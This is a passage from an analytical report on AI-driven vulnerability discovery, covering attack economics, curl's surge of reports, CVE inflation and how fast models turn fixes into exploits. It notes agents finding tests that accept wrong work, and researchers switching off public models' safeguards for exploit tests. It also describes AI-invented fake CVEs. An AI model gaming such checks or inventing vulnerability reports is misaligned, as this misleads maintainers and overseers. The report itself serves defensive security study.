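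Agents are more likely to exploit a flaw when few steps separate it from its effect. If each of four steps works 80% of the time, an agent completes all four only 41% of the time. The number of steps mainly affects how soon someone can exploit a flaw, as shown by Mythos Preview's failure to exploit Linux kernel flaws over a network. A crash can be enough to confirm a memory error, but a working exploit can take much more work. For many logic flaws the gap is smaller. Logging in without a password, for example, both confirms the flaw and exploits it.

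No controlled experiment has tested any of these explanations, and several make the same predictions. Several predict that agents will find flaws in old C code early, because it is usually publicly readable, full of past fixes and easy to check with a memory checker.

### How AI-found flaws differ from others

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. It covers disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026 and separates the flaws that AI probably discovered from the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine over a network.

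| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

The high-risk figures come from Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, and use Google's own ratings rather than the standard severity scale. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a high-risk flaw as one that attackers can exploit reliably, usually on a wide scale, without overcoming any major obstacle. AI-found flaws were twice as likely to allow remote code execution as other flaws, but hardly more likely to be high risk. Many of them could evidently do serious damage, but only if an attacker overcomes a further obstacle.

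Google writes that the difference "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems", as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. It does not conclude that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. The programs direct agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries between users with different privileges. Antipov also lists C and C++ libraries and the software that runs virtual machines.

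A hypothetical example shows how this choice could explain the whole gap. Suppose that 60% of the flaws in exposed infrastructure code allow remote code execution, compared with 20% of flaws elsewhere, no matter who finds them. If three quarters of the flaws AI finds are in infrastructure code, 50% of the flaws it finds will allow remote code execution. If only 15% of the flaws found by other means are in infrastructure code, 26% of those will. These percentages match Google's, although in this example AI is no better than anyone else at finding serious flaws.

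The comparison group could also make AI-found flaws look more serious if it contained many trivial entries. Antipov mentions one open-source project that accounted for about 5,000 CVEs from January to August 2026, partly because it assigns numbers automatically. Google's figures imply about 61,000 disclosures over that period. Even if all 5,000 were low risk, excluding them would lower the low-risk share of other flaws only from 69% to about 66%, so they can't explain much of the difference.

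Missing credits are a bigger problem, because CVE entries have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. Google therefore compared flaws publicly credited to AI with all the others, which must include many uncredited AI finds. If research teams are more likely to announce a serious flaw than a minor one, the AI-found group will look more serious than it should.

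In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, written for the security company Securin, Verma (2026) found only 186 CVEs publicly credited to AI among tens of thousands. Memory errors made up 50% of the AI-credited CVEs and 18% of all CVEs from 2026. Injection flaws, in which a program treats outside data as commands, made up 4% of the AI-credited group and 23% of all 2026 CVEs. The article gives somewhat different percentages for the same comparison elsewhere, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

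The shortage of injection flaws seems to count against the prediction that flaws that are easy to check surface first. A machine can often confirm an injection flaw by checking whether its command ran, so agents should find many of them early. The choice of targets may again explain the shortage. On Anthropic's dashboard, only one of the 79 flaws in C and C++ projects is an injection flaw, compared with five of the 16 in other languages. The sample is small, but the share in other languages is no lower than the 23% among all CVEs.

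It is also unclear whether attackers are more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others. In Verma's data, attackers had exploited 2.2% of AI-found flaws, compared with 0.5% of all CVEs from 2026, but that 2.2% is only four flaws. In Garrity's count for VulnCheck, the share was 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

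### A tentative order

The table below lists classes of flaw in the order people will likely confirm them, earliest first, as agents search more kinds of software. An agent may notice a flaw long before anyone confirms it. This delay matters most for gaps in written rules. Agents already come across these gaps during ordinary work, but people can take much longer to agree that a gap is a flaw, as the airline example showed.

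Memory errors that depend on timing are a special case, because the crash may not happen again on demand. Bajaj and colleagues' agent needed several hours and many failed attempts to work out the cause of one such crash, though it did so without human help.

| Class of flaw | Evidence for its place | Confidence | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors that crash a program reliably | Most early AI finds were of this kind, and machines can confirm them | High that they came first, low that cheap checking is the main reason | Searches that spend equal effort on every class confirm others just as early |
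| Tests that accept wrong work | Agents find these gaps without being asked, and a passed test confirms the find to the agent | Medium, because the test's owner may not notice | Agents asked to look for such gaps in everyday tests rarely find any |
| Broken rules that most software shares, such as needing a password to log in | 12 of the 95 public CVEs from Anthropic, and the criminals' zero-day | Medium | Most reports of this kind turn out to be false alarms |
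| Injection flaws | Machines can confirm many of them, but they are rare among credited AI finds | Low | They stay rare after agents have searched web software as thoroughly as C code |
| Memory errors that depend on timing | Bajaj and colleagues found one that had survived years of fuzzing, but confirming it was slow | Low to medium | Agents reproduce them as quickly as other memory errors |
| Broken rules specific to one program | Someone has to know the rule, although finds that no automatic test can confirm have already doubled at firms with a strong model | Low | Outsiders confirm them as quickly as the program's own developers |
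| Gaps in written rules and policies | Agents come across them early, but whether they count as flaws depends on what the author meant | Low | Independent reviewers quickly agree on which gaps are flaws |

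## Which systems were protected mainly because attacking them did not pay?

To profit from a new flaw, a criminal must first find it and build a working exploit. That work costs the same whether the exploit reaches ten computers or ten million. Attackers recover the cost most easily from software that many people use, or from a few victims who can pay a lot. A system with few users, none of whom can pay much, may go unattacked for years, even if it would be easy to break into.

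Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put this in a simple formula. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Counting possible targets instead of victims, an attack pays when

number of targets × chance of success × gain per victim > fixed cost

Suppose an exploit costs $50,000, works on 1% of the computers that run a program, and earns $1,000 from each victim. Each computer is then worth $10 to the attacker on average, so the attack pays only if more than 5,000 computers run the program. If the exploit's cost falls a hundredfold, to $500, the break-even number falls to 50.

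The table applies these invented figures to an invented software market with many small programs and a few large ones.

| Users of each program | Number of such programs | Profit from each at a fixed cost of $50,000 | Profit from each at a fixed cost of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $9,950,000 | $9,999,500 |
| 100,000 | 10 | $950,000 | $999,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $99,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Loss of $40,000 | $9,500 |
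| 100 | 10,000 | Loss of $49,000 | $500 |

The lower cost raises the number of programs worth attacking from 111 to 11,111, but the number of people exposed rises only from 3 million to 5 million. The most popular program is still by far the most profitable target.

Exploits cost less for programs with few users, which usually have weaker defenses. But Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is not a thousand times cheaper than one for a program with 10 million.

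### Do attackers behave as if exploits were expensive?

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested the idea on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. In their model, attackers who target large numbers of machines keep using an old exploit until enough people have installed the fix to make a new exploit worth its cost. A second exploit for the same version of a program adds cost but brings hardly any new victims. The model therefore predicts that these attackers will use one flaw per version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and adopt new ones slowly.

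The data supported all three predictions. Allodi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that web attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. Their data predate AI agents, but the model suggests that much cheaper exploits would show up as mass attackers using more flaws per program and switching to new ones sooner.

The cost of an exploit only partly explains why attacking some systems did not pay. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) asks why most people escape regular harm even though they ignore most security advice. Security engineers often plan for an attacker who will try everything against one target. Two billion internet users could not each face such an attacker, since even two million attackers would have a thousand users each to target.

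Herley separates attacks whose total work barely rises with the number of victims, such as mass emails, from attacks that take work for every target. Guessing a password from the name of someone's dog may open an account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would take too much work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who work on each target individually need victims of above-average value and a way to identify them.

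In the invented example, each target is worth $10, so an attack that needed $12 of somebody's time per target would lose money even if the exploit were free. Systems protected this way lose that protection only if agents also take over the work on each target.

### The case that obscure systems lose their protection

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws professionally, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a shortage of expert attention has protected much of the world's software. Exploit developers studied dull subjects, such as how programs draw fonts, because that knowledge helped them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. The best developers ignored many routers, printers and other unglamorous devices because a reliable Chrome exploit was worth more than the ransom a criminal could earn by attacking one.

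Ptacek thinks organizations everywhere came to rely on this neglect, and that it will end once agents can examine the systems people ignored. He worries less about browsers and phones, which have well-funded security teams and update themselves. The neglected devices are in regional banks and hospital chains, and someone may have to drive there and press a button to fix one.

This argument differs slightly from the threshold argument. In the table, a program with 10,000 users was worth attacking even at the old price, but a skilled attacker with time for only a few campaigns a year would have chosen larger programs. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* makes the same distinction. Many weakly defended targets may have been worth more than they cost to attack, and escaped because attackers had too little labor to reach them. Agents would expose these targets by adding labor, even if each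 attack cost as much as before.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the "long tail" of systems that each have few users, particularly niche web services and the poorly maintained software inside devices. An attacker who gets in through such a component may be able to reach more valuable parts of the same network, so the number of users can be a poor guide to what an attack is worth. The work is a position paper and does not measure how often such attacks happen.

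An attacker can still profit from an unreliable agent. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note that if a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

There is good evidence that finding flaws has become cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the earliest test, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells security testing and already knew the flaw was there.

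Hiding the source code does not seem to keep finding bugs expensive. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel without being told what to look for. DeepSeek's model was the cheapest, at $11 per distinct bug. In the early part of its search, a more expensive model found 51 bugs for about $1,500, or $29 each. Windows is well known, but much of the software in routers and printers is also closed-source.

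These costs cover only finding flaws, but the threshold also includes the cost of building a working exploit. One of Ptacek's friends at a large vendor expects layered defenses to keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find. Another researcher doubts that agents can reproduce techniques that nobody has written down. Both objections probably apply more to phones and browsers than to neglected printers.

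### What exploit prices can show

Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* points out that prices at the top of the exploit market have risen, whereas one might expect them to fall if finding flaws were becoming cheap. Brokers, who buy exploits to resell, offered at most $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. They now offer $7 million to $9 million for a way into a modern smartphone that needs no action from its owner.

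Vlcek attributes this to buyers paying for exclusivity. A flaw that any public model can find is worth almost nothing, because defenders will soon find it too. Flaws that only one party can find become more valuable as the rest lose value. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells a search tool that it presents as better than prompting a public model, so the company benefits if customers believe this explanation.

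The prices are weak evidence about AI's effect. They rose by about 19% a year between 2016 and 2019, and have risen by 16% to 20% a year since then. The trend began long before agents could find such flaws and has not clearly changed. Prices may have risen because phone makers improved their defenses, because governments had more to spend, or because each attack now needs several flaws instead of one.

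AI could also push exploit prices both down and up. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" for an exploit whose flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about, but which somebody will probably find soon because AI models search the software so heavily. A buyer should pay less for such an exploit because it may stop working at any time. But a buyer who needs lasting access must replace exploits more often, which raises demand.

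Even expensive exploits may be getting easier to build. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW took six days to build an attack on Chrome that combined three bugs. This is a single case, and XBOW's staff are specialists.

The larger problem is that the top prices are for the best-defended products in the world. Nobody publishes comparable prices for flaws in obscure products such as hospital printers. Vlcek himself accepts that finding simple flaws has become cheap, "especially in code that never received serious scrutiny", which is close to what Ptacek argues. Vlcek adds that the most damaging flaw for a typical company is in something like its file transfer tool, and that an ordinary mistake in one such product, MOVEit, let attackers breach thousands of organizations. Obscure systems could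 therefore be losing their protection even while phone exploits sell for record prices.

### Do users of the same models find the same flaws?

Vlcek also claims that researchers, defenders and attackers who use the same public models draw on "one shared brain". If so, a defender who runs a public model should find most of the weaknesses an attacker would find with the same model.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who says reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from about 10 a week to between 5 and 10 a day in early 2026. Each day, the list also began to receive reports of the same bug from different people, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. New kernel documentation notes that several researchers often report bugs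 found with the same tools on the same day.

More reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched independently. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so five times as many reports would give about 25 times as many matches. But volume alone doesn't easily explain why matching reports so often arrive on the same day.

Controlled tests support the claim for some flaws. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs found by coding agents with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. For a typical type of bug, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna was about six times as likely to find a bug that another Luna run had found as one that humans had fixed. Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the human-fixed bugs that Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it missed every time. If the models had picked bugs at random within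 each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

But repeated runs of the same model also differ a good deal. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each model searched the same software twice. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws from the two runs turned up in both. In Simecek and colleagues' benchmark of 95 flaws, a single run found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, and one run of each of the four leading models would be expected to find only slightly more, 68.

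*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) suggests which flaws different people tend to find in common. Of the flaws that a model found and Snyk's scanner also flagged, 85% appeared in all five of the model's runs. About half of the models' other reports appeared in only one run. Snyk sells scanners, and some of those other reports may be false alarms. Still, the pattern fits the other tests, in which everyone finds the easy flaws and luck matters more for the hard ones.

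Vlcek also says, without giving figures, that different search tools produce findings that "barely overlap". This seems to conflict with his first claim, but both can be true if the first applies to easy flaws and the second to hard ones.

When a flaw is hard to find, the outcome depends on how much each side searches. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw in 5% of runs. If the defender runs the model once and the attacker runs it 20 times, there is a 61% chance that only the attacker finds the flaw. If both run it 20 times, the chance falls to 23%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that defenders fix any flaw they find.

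Shared models protect a system only if some defender searches it for flaws. Chauvin describes an attacker's stock of flaws as those the attacker has found minus those the defender has also found. If a device's maker has gone out of business, there may be no defender looking, so the attacker's stock stays whole. Ten criminals who find the same flaw in such a device can all use it, even though none of them can sell it for much.

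### Whom attackers have chosen so far

If obscure systems were already losing their protection, attacks should be spreading to less popular products. Google's count of zero-days, the best available, was 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

Of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 43 were in technology made for businesses and other organizations, a record 48% but up only slightly from 46% the year before. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of the 43. Twenty vendors had just one zero-day each, so attackers do look beyond the most popular products. But according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025’s 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*, Microsoft had 25, Google 11 and Apple 8, together almost half of the total. Business technology can also be widely used. The frequent targets included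 Cisco and Fortinet, whose equipment is in offices worldwide.

Most of these attacks are also poor tests of the threshold. Charrier and colleagues attributed only nine zero-days to groups that probably or certainly wanted money, up from five in 2024 but below the ten in 2023. Spies and the companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for most of the other attributed cases. They may pay far more for access to one person's phone than any ransom would bring in.

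Markovic reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11. Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, and Greig quotes its conclusion that attackers are quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Attackers have used only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

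The criminals who apparently used AI to find a login bypass also chose software with many users, as attackers did when flaws were harder to find. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that the bypass worked against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The Next Web reports that the group had a record of mass exploitation and was planning another such attack, which Google believes it prevented.

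None of this is strong evidence that obscure systems are still safe. Google can count only attacks that somebody notices, and few people watch obscure systems. Charrier and colleagues think even their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks is too low, because most such devices can't run the usual tools for detecting attacks. The figures also count flaws, so they don't show whether the victims were large or small.

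Small victims were never as safe as obscure software, because a small firm that runs widely used software is one more target for an exploit whose cost attackers have already recovered. Zeltser (2011) predicted that attackers would pursue small and medium-sized businesses in bulk, and later added that ransomware gangs had hit them disproportionately hard.

### The costs that cheap exploits leave in place

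Attackers still have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and forward the money irreversibly. A mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits bank theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does, and cites this as the reason such passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances.

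Control of an ordinary computer was worth even less. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, even a $500 exploit would have to infect about 2,800 to 5,000 machines to break even. But Herley's figures come from the early days of ransomware. A criminal who can lock an organization's files doesn't need to sell access, and a ransom in cryptocurrency avoids the problem of reversible transfers.

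Finding the right victims also costs money. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few signs are that reliable, so criminals miss many people who would be worth attacking.

Running an attack also takes work, which according to Allodi and colleagues includes disguising the malicious software and replacing internet addresses that defenders have blocked. Criminals must also avoid arrest, and a hundred small campaigns create a hundred groups of victims who might go to the police. Suppose this work and risk add $5,000 to the cost of each campaign in the invented example. The hundredfold fall in the price of an exploit then lowers the total fixed cost only tenfold, from $55,000 to $5,500. The break-even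 number of users falls from 5,500 to 550, so programs with 100 users would still not be worth attacking.

Agents may also reduce some of these costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. An ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, and fewer than 5% of its results were wrong. An attacker who can cheaply sort through each victim's files can earn more per victim and doesn't need to know in advance who is worth attacking. Chauvin expects break-ins by agents to remain a problem long after defenders have fixed most of the flaws that models can find.

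So far, the business of cybercrime seems to have changed less than the technology. Early research by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, described in netwars' *The Sutton effect*, found that AI coding tools had made little difference to that business. Much low-level crime was already automated.

These remaining costs protect some obscure systems much better than others. The owner of an unusual home gadget may stay unprofitable to attack even if exploits cost nothing, because they have little that a criminal can easily sell. A hospital with old networked equipment is more exposed, because it needs its systems back quickly and may be able to pay a ransom. Many other hospitals own the same equipment, so an attacker could reuse the same exploit. The hospital's main protection may have been that nobody skilled had taken the time to look for weaknesses.

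## What happens to flaws that are known but not yet fixed?

A criminal who wants to break into that hospital may not need to find a new flaw. Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws in 2026 to flaws that were already public, and equipment that is hard to update can keep such flaws for years. After someone reports a flaw, people have to judge whether it is real, write a fix, release it and install it on every affected machine. Bressers (2026), in *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan*, observes that finding a vulnerability now takes much less effort, while fixing one takes as much as before.

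Reviewing reported flaws can cost far more than searching for them. In his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg cites an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company prices at $128,000. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast Security has reason to make the problem look large because it sells tools to address it. But even if the review cost a tenth as much, making the scan free would save only about 2% of the total.

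### Curl's reports, from invented flaws to real ones

Stenberg has published an unusually detailed record of how AI changed the reports that curl receives. Many of the 2025 reports were worthless, and Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) puts the share that described a real vulnerability at under 5%. One report in Stenberg's talk named a function curl doesn't have and described a crash that never happened. Curl was paying rewards for real flaws at the time, so people could send in whatever a model produced and hope to be paid.

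Curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move to GitHub a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. Reports had fallen in the meantime, but they then returned in greater numbers and with much better quality. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's April blog post, describes reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities. That share is at least as high as in 2024, before the poor AI reports arrived.

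Ending the rewards may have discouraged some of the people who sent invented flaws, but it can't explain why good reports increased. Better models could explain both changes. According to Willison, Stenberg wrote in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

Good reports also take more work. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that cites an invented function, but Stenberg estimates that a typical report now takes hours to days to assess, and that the better ones take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, it can usually fix it quickly. Many reports are duplicates, as they are for the Linux kernel. Fixes also lead to new reports, because researchers have their models search each newly published fix for omissions and for similar mistakes nearby.

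Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg writes that they felt relieved within days and caught up on neglected work, and that no emergency arose. Paying customers still had support during the pause, but no other company signed up for it, so he concludes that commercial users were not worried. One quiet month is weak evidence that the pause was safe, because an attacker who found a flaw in July could still be using it, and Stenberg says it is too early to know. He had expected many saved-up reports in August. They did not come at once, but by 18 September curl had 20 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

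The curl team brought that release forward by two weeks, partly because of one serious flaw, and published 24 CVEs with it on 14 October. Stenberg wrote in an email on 16 October that the team also had to adapt the fixes to three older versions that some users still run, which took 55 separate patches. About ten new reports a day arrived the following week. If each took four hours to assess, five people would have had to work on them full time.

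In response, curl began handling flaws of low or medium severity in public. These make up over 90% of submissions, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Anyone can now help assess a report or correct a fix. Attackers can also read the reports, sometimes weeks before a release contains the fix, and Stenberg sees no way to avoid this.

Curl also joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only five identified a vulnerability. Ordinary bugs made up 80%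 of this batch, compared with 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026, partly because curl decided to be stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

Labeling a bug a vulnerability creates much of the work. In September, the security company AISLE sent curl 160 bugs that it had found while looking for vulnerabilities but had judged not to be vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's email of 25 September, the curl team fixed the ones it wanted to, in no particular order and with no deadline. A vulnerability, however, needs a severity rating, a CVE, a written advisory that says which versions it affects, and fixes for the older versions. When Anthropic's service sent 25 more findings in early December, Stenberg postponed them all until after the next release, for which the team already had 19 CVEs to publish.

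By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in May the team had projected about 55 for the whole year. It had fixed only about 170 in the previous 28 years. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl that spring, but this didn't mean curl had few flaws left. Later searchers had better tools and made many more attempts, and the record doesn't show which mattered more.

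Stenberg is convinced that the wave will end, but doesn't know whether that will take six months or four years. In *Daniel's week* for 26 June, he suggests watching the median age of newly reported flaws. Searchers will mostly report old flaws while they work through the backlog, and only recent ones will remain once they finish it. By June, the median age of flaws reported in curl had not dropped much. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that in November Linus Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted fixes in Linux had peaked.

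### Why the number of CVEs doesn't measure danger

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the 2025 total. Hendrix and Faler also report that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, a record for one month. Each new version of the Linux kernel used to come with about 500 CVEs. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the number rose to about 1,000 with version 7.0 and to more than 1,500 with version 7.2.

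A CVE number records that a flaw exists, and the bodies that issue these numbers set very different thresholds. The Linux kernel's developers issue their own. They reason that almost any kernel bug that can affect a running system might be a vulnerability, according to Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). TechSpot notes that the vast majority of kernel CVEs are low priority or affect obsolete parts of the code.

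Curl's maintainers would like to refuse CVEs for flaws that could hardly affect anyone. Stenberg describes AI reports that combine curl's options in sequences no real program is likely to use. But whoever found the flaw can appeal a refusal, and another body may then issue the CVE, so the maintainers can turn away only the weakest cases. Of the flaws they published between January and mid-October 2026, they rated only one as high severity, the first since 2023. It could let an attacker run their own code, but only after what Stenberg calls a long series of bad luck.

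Some CVE entries describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries still reached the US government's official vulnerability database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of danger than the number disclosed. Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by about two thirds between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, while disclosures rose by over 80%. Hundreds of new CVEs still appear for every flaw that attackers use, so an organization that treats every CVE as urgent will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

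### What a fix tells an attacker

Once a developer releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the code to see what changed, instead of searching the whole program for the flaw. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take specialists days or weeks, which gave users time to install the fix. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

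*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this delay AI removes. The researchers gave several of Anthropic's models recent fixes for Firefox and Windows and counted how many the models could turn into working exploits.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview managed to trigger | 14 | 18 |
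| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits by Opus 4.8, a publicly available model | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Both times are shorter than the time it takes fixes to reach users. For the Firefox flaws, the fix was visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained it. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's devices, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

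Besides developing an exploit, an attacker must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Comparing these hours with WannaCry's 59 days, which covered everything up to the attack, would therefore be misleading. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's defenses, and the Windows flaws help only someone who already has an account on the machine. The researchers also switched off the safeguards on the public models. More than half of the fixes did not lead to an exploit in three tries, so the old delay still protects users from some flaws.

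The results undermine the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which fixes can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think such ratings, which assume a human attacker, may have to change.

A simple model shows how much the delay was worth. Suppose that half of the machines still unprotected install a fix every *h* days, and that attackers have an exploit *t* days after the fix becomes public. The average time that a machine spends exposed to the exploit is then

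(*h* ÷ 0.693) × (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

The first factor is the average time an unprotected machine stays that way after the exploit appears, and the second is the share of machines still unprotected when it appears. (The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The table uses invented installation speeds.

| Exploit appears after | Half install every 7 days | Half install every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days | 42 minutes | Almost zero |
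| 14 days | 2.5 days | 32 minutes |
| 1 day | 9.1 days | 2.0 days |

If exploits appear after one day instead of 59, average exposure in the first column rises about 300-fold. Installing fixes more than three times as fast then cuts that exposure by less than a factor of five. To bring average exposure back to 42 minutes, half of the remaining machines would have to install the fix every six and a half hours. Faster installation is well worth having, but it can't restore the protection machines had when exploits took longer to appear. The model also assumes that every machine eventually gets the fix.

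Many known flaws remain in released software even after its developers have written a fix. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, describes projects that fixed a vulnerability in their main code but forgot to add the fix to the version people use. The flaw is then public and still present in the latest release. Nisimi says he has found thousands of such gaps, although his company sells security products and the count will include many minor cases.

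Curl has a related problem because thousands of Windows programs carry their own copy of its code. A large American power company found such a copy on its machines, with several publicly known vulnerabilities, and asked Stenberg's team to update it. The team couldn't, because only whoever built that copy knows how they built it, and a wrong replacement would probably crash the program that depends on it. The company had to find out which program had installed the file, then wait for that program's maker to update it.

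### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented case of criminals using AI to find a new flaw is still the login bypass that Google disclosed in May 2026. Google believes it stopped the planned attack. Most of what officials have described since is more ordinary.

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illicitly resold access to stronger ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around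 the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

Allodi and colleagues' model of attackers would predict roughly this. Criminals who attack large numbers of machines have little reason to look for new flaws while so many machines lack existing fixes. However, attacks that use new flaws are harder to notice than attacks that use familiar ones. The agencies' reports are therefore good evidence that known methods have become easier to use, but weaker evidence that new ones are rare.

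The British finding is encouraging for organizations that can follow good practice, including installing fixes promptly, but less so for those that can't. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets, which often have fixed maintenance windows, software that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that forbid downtime.

### Who gains when repair speeds up

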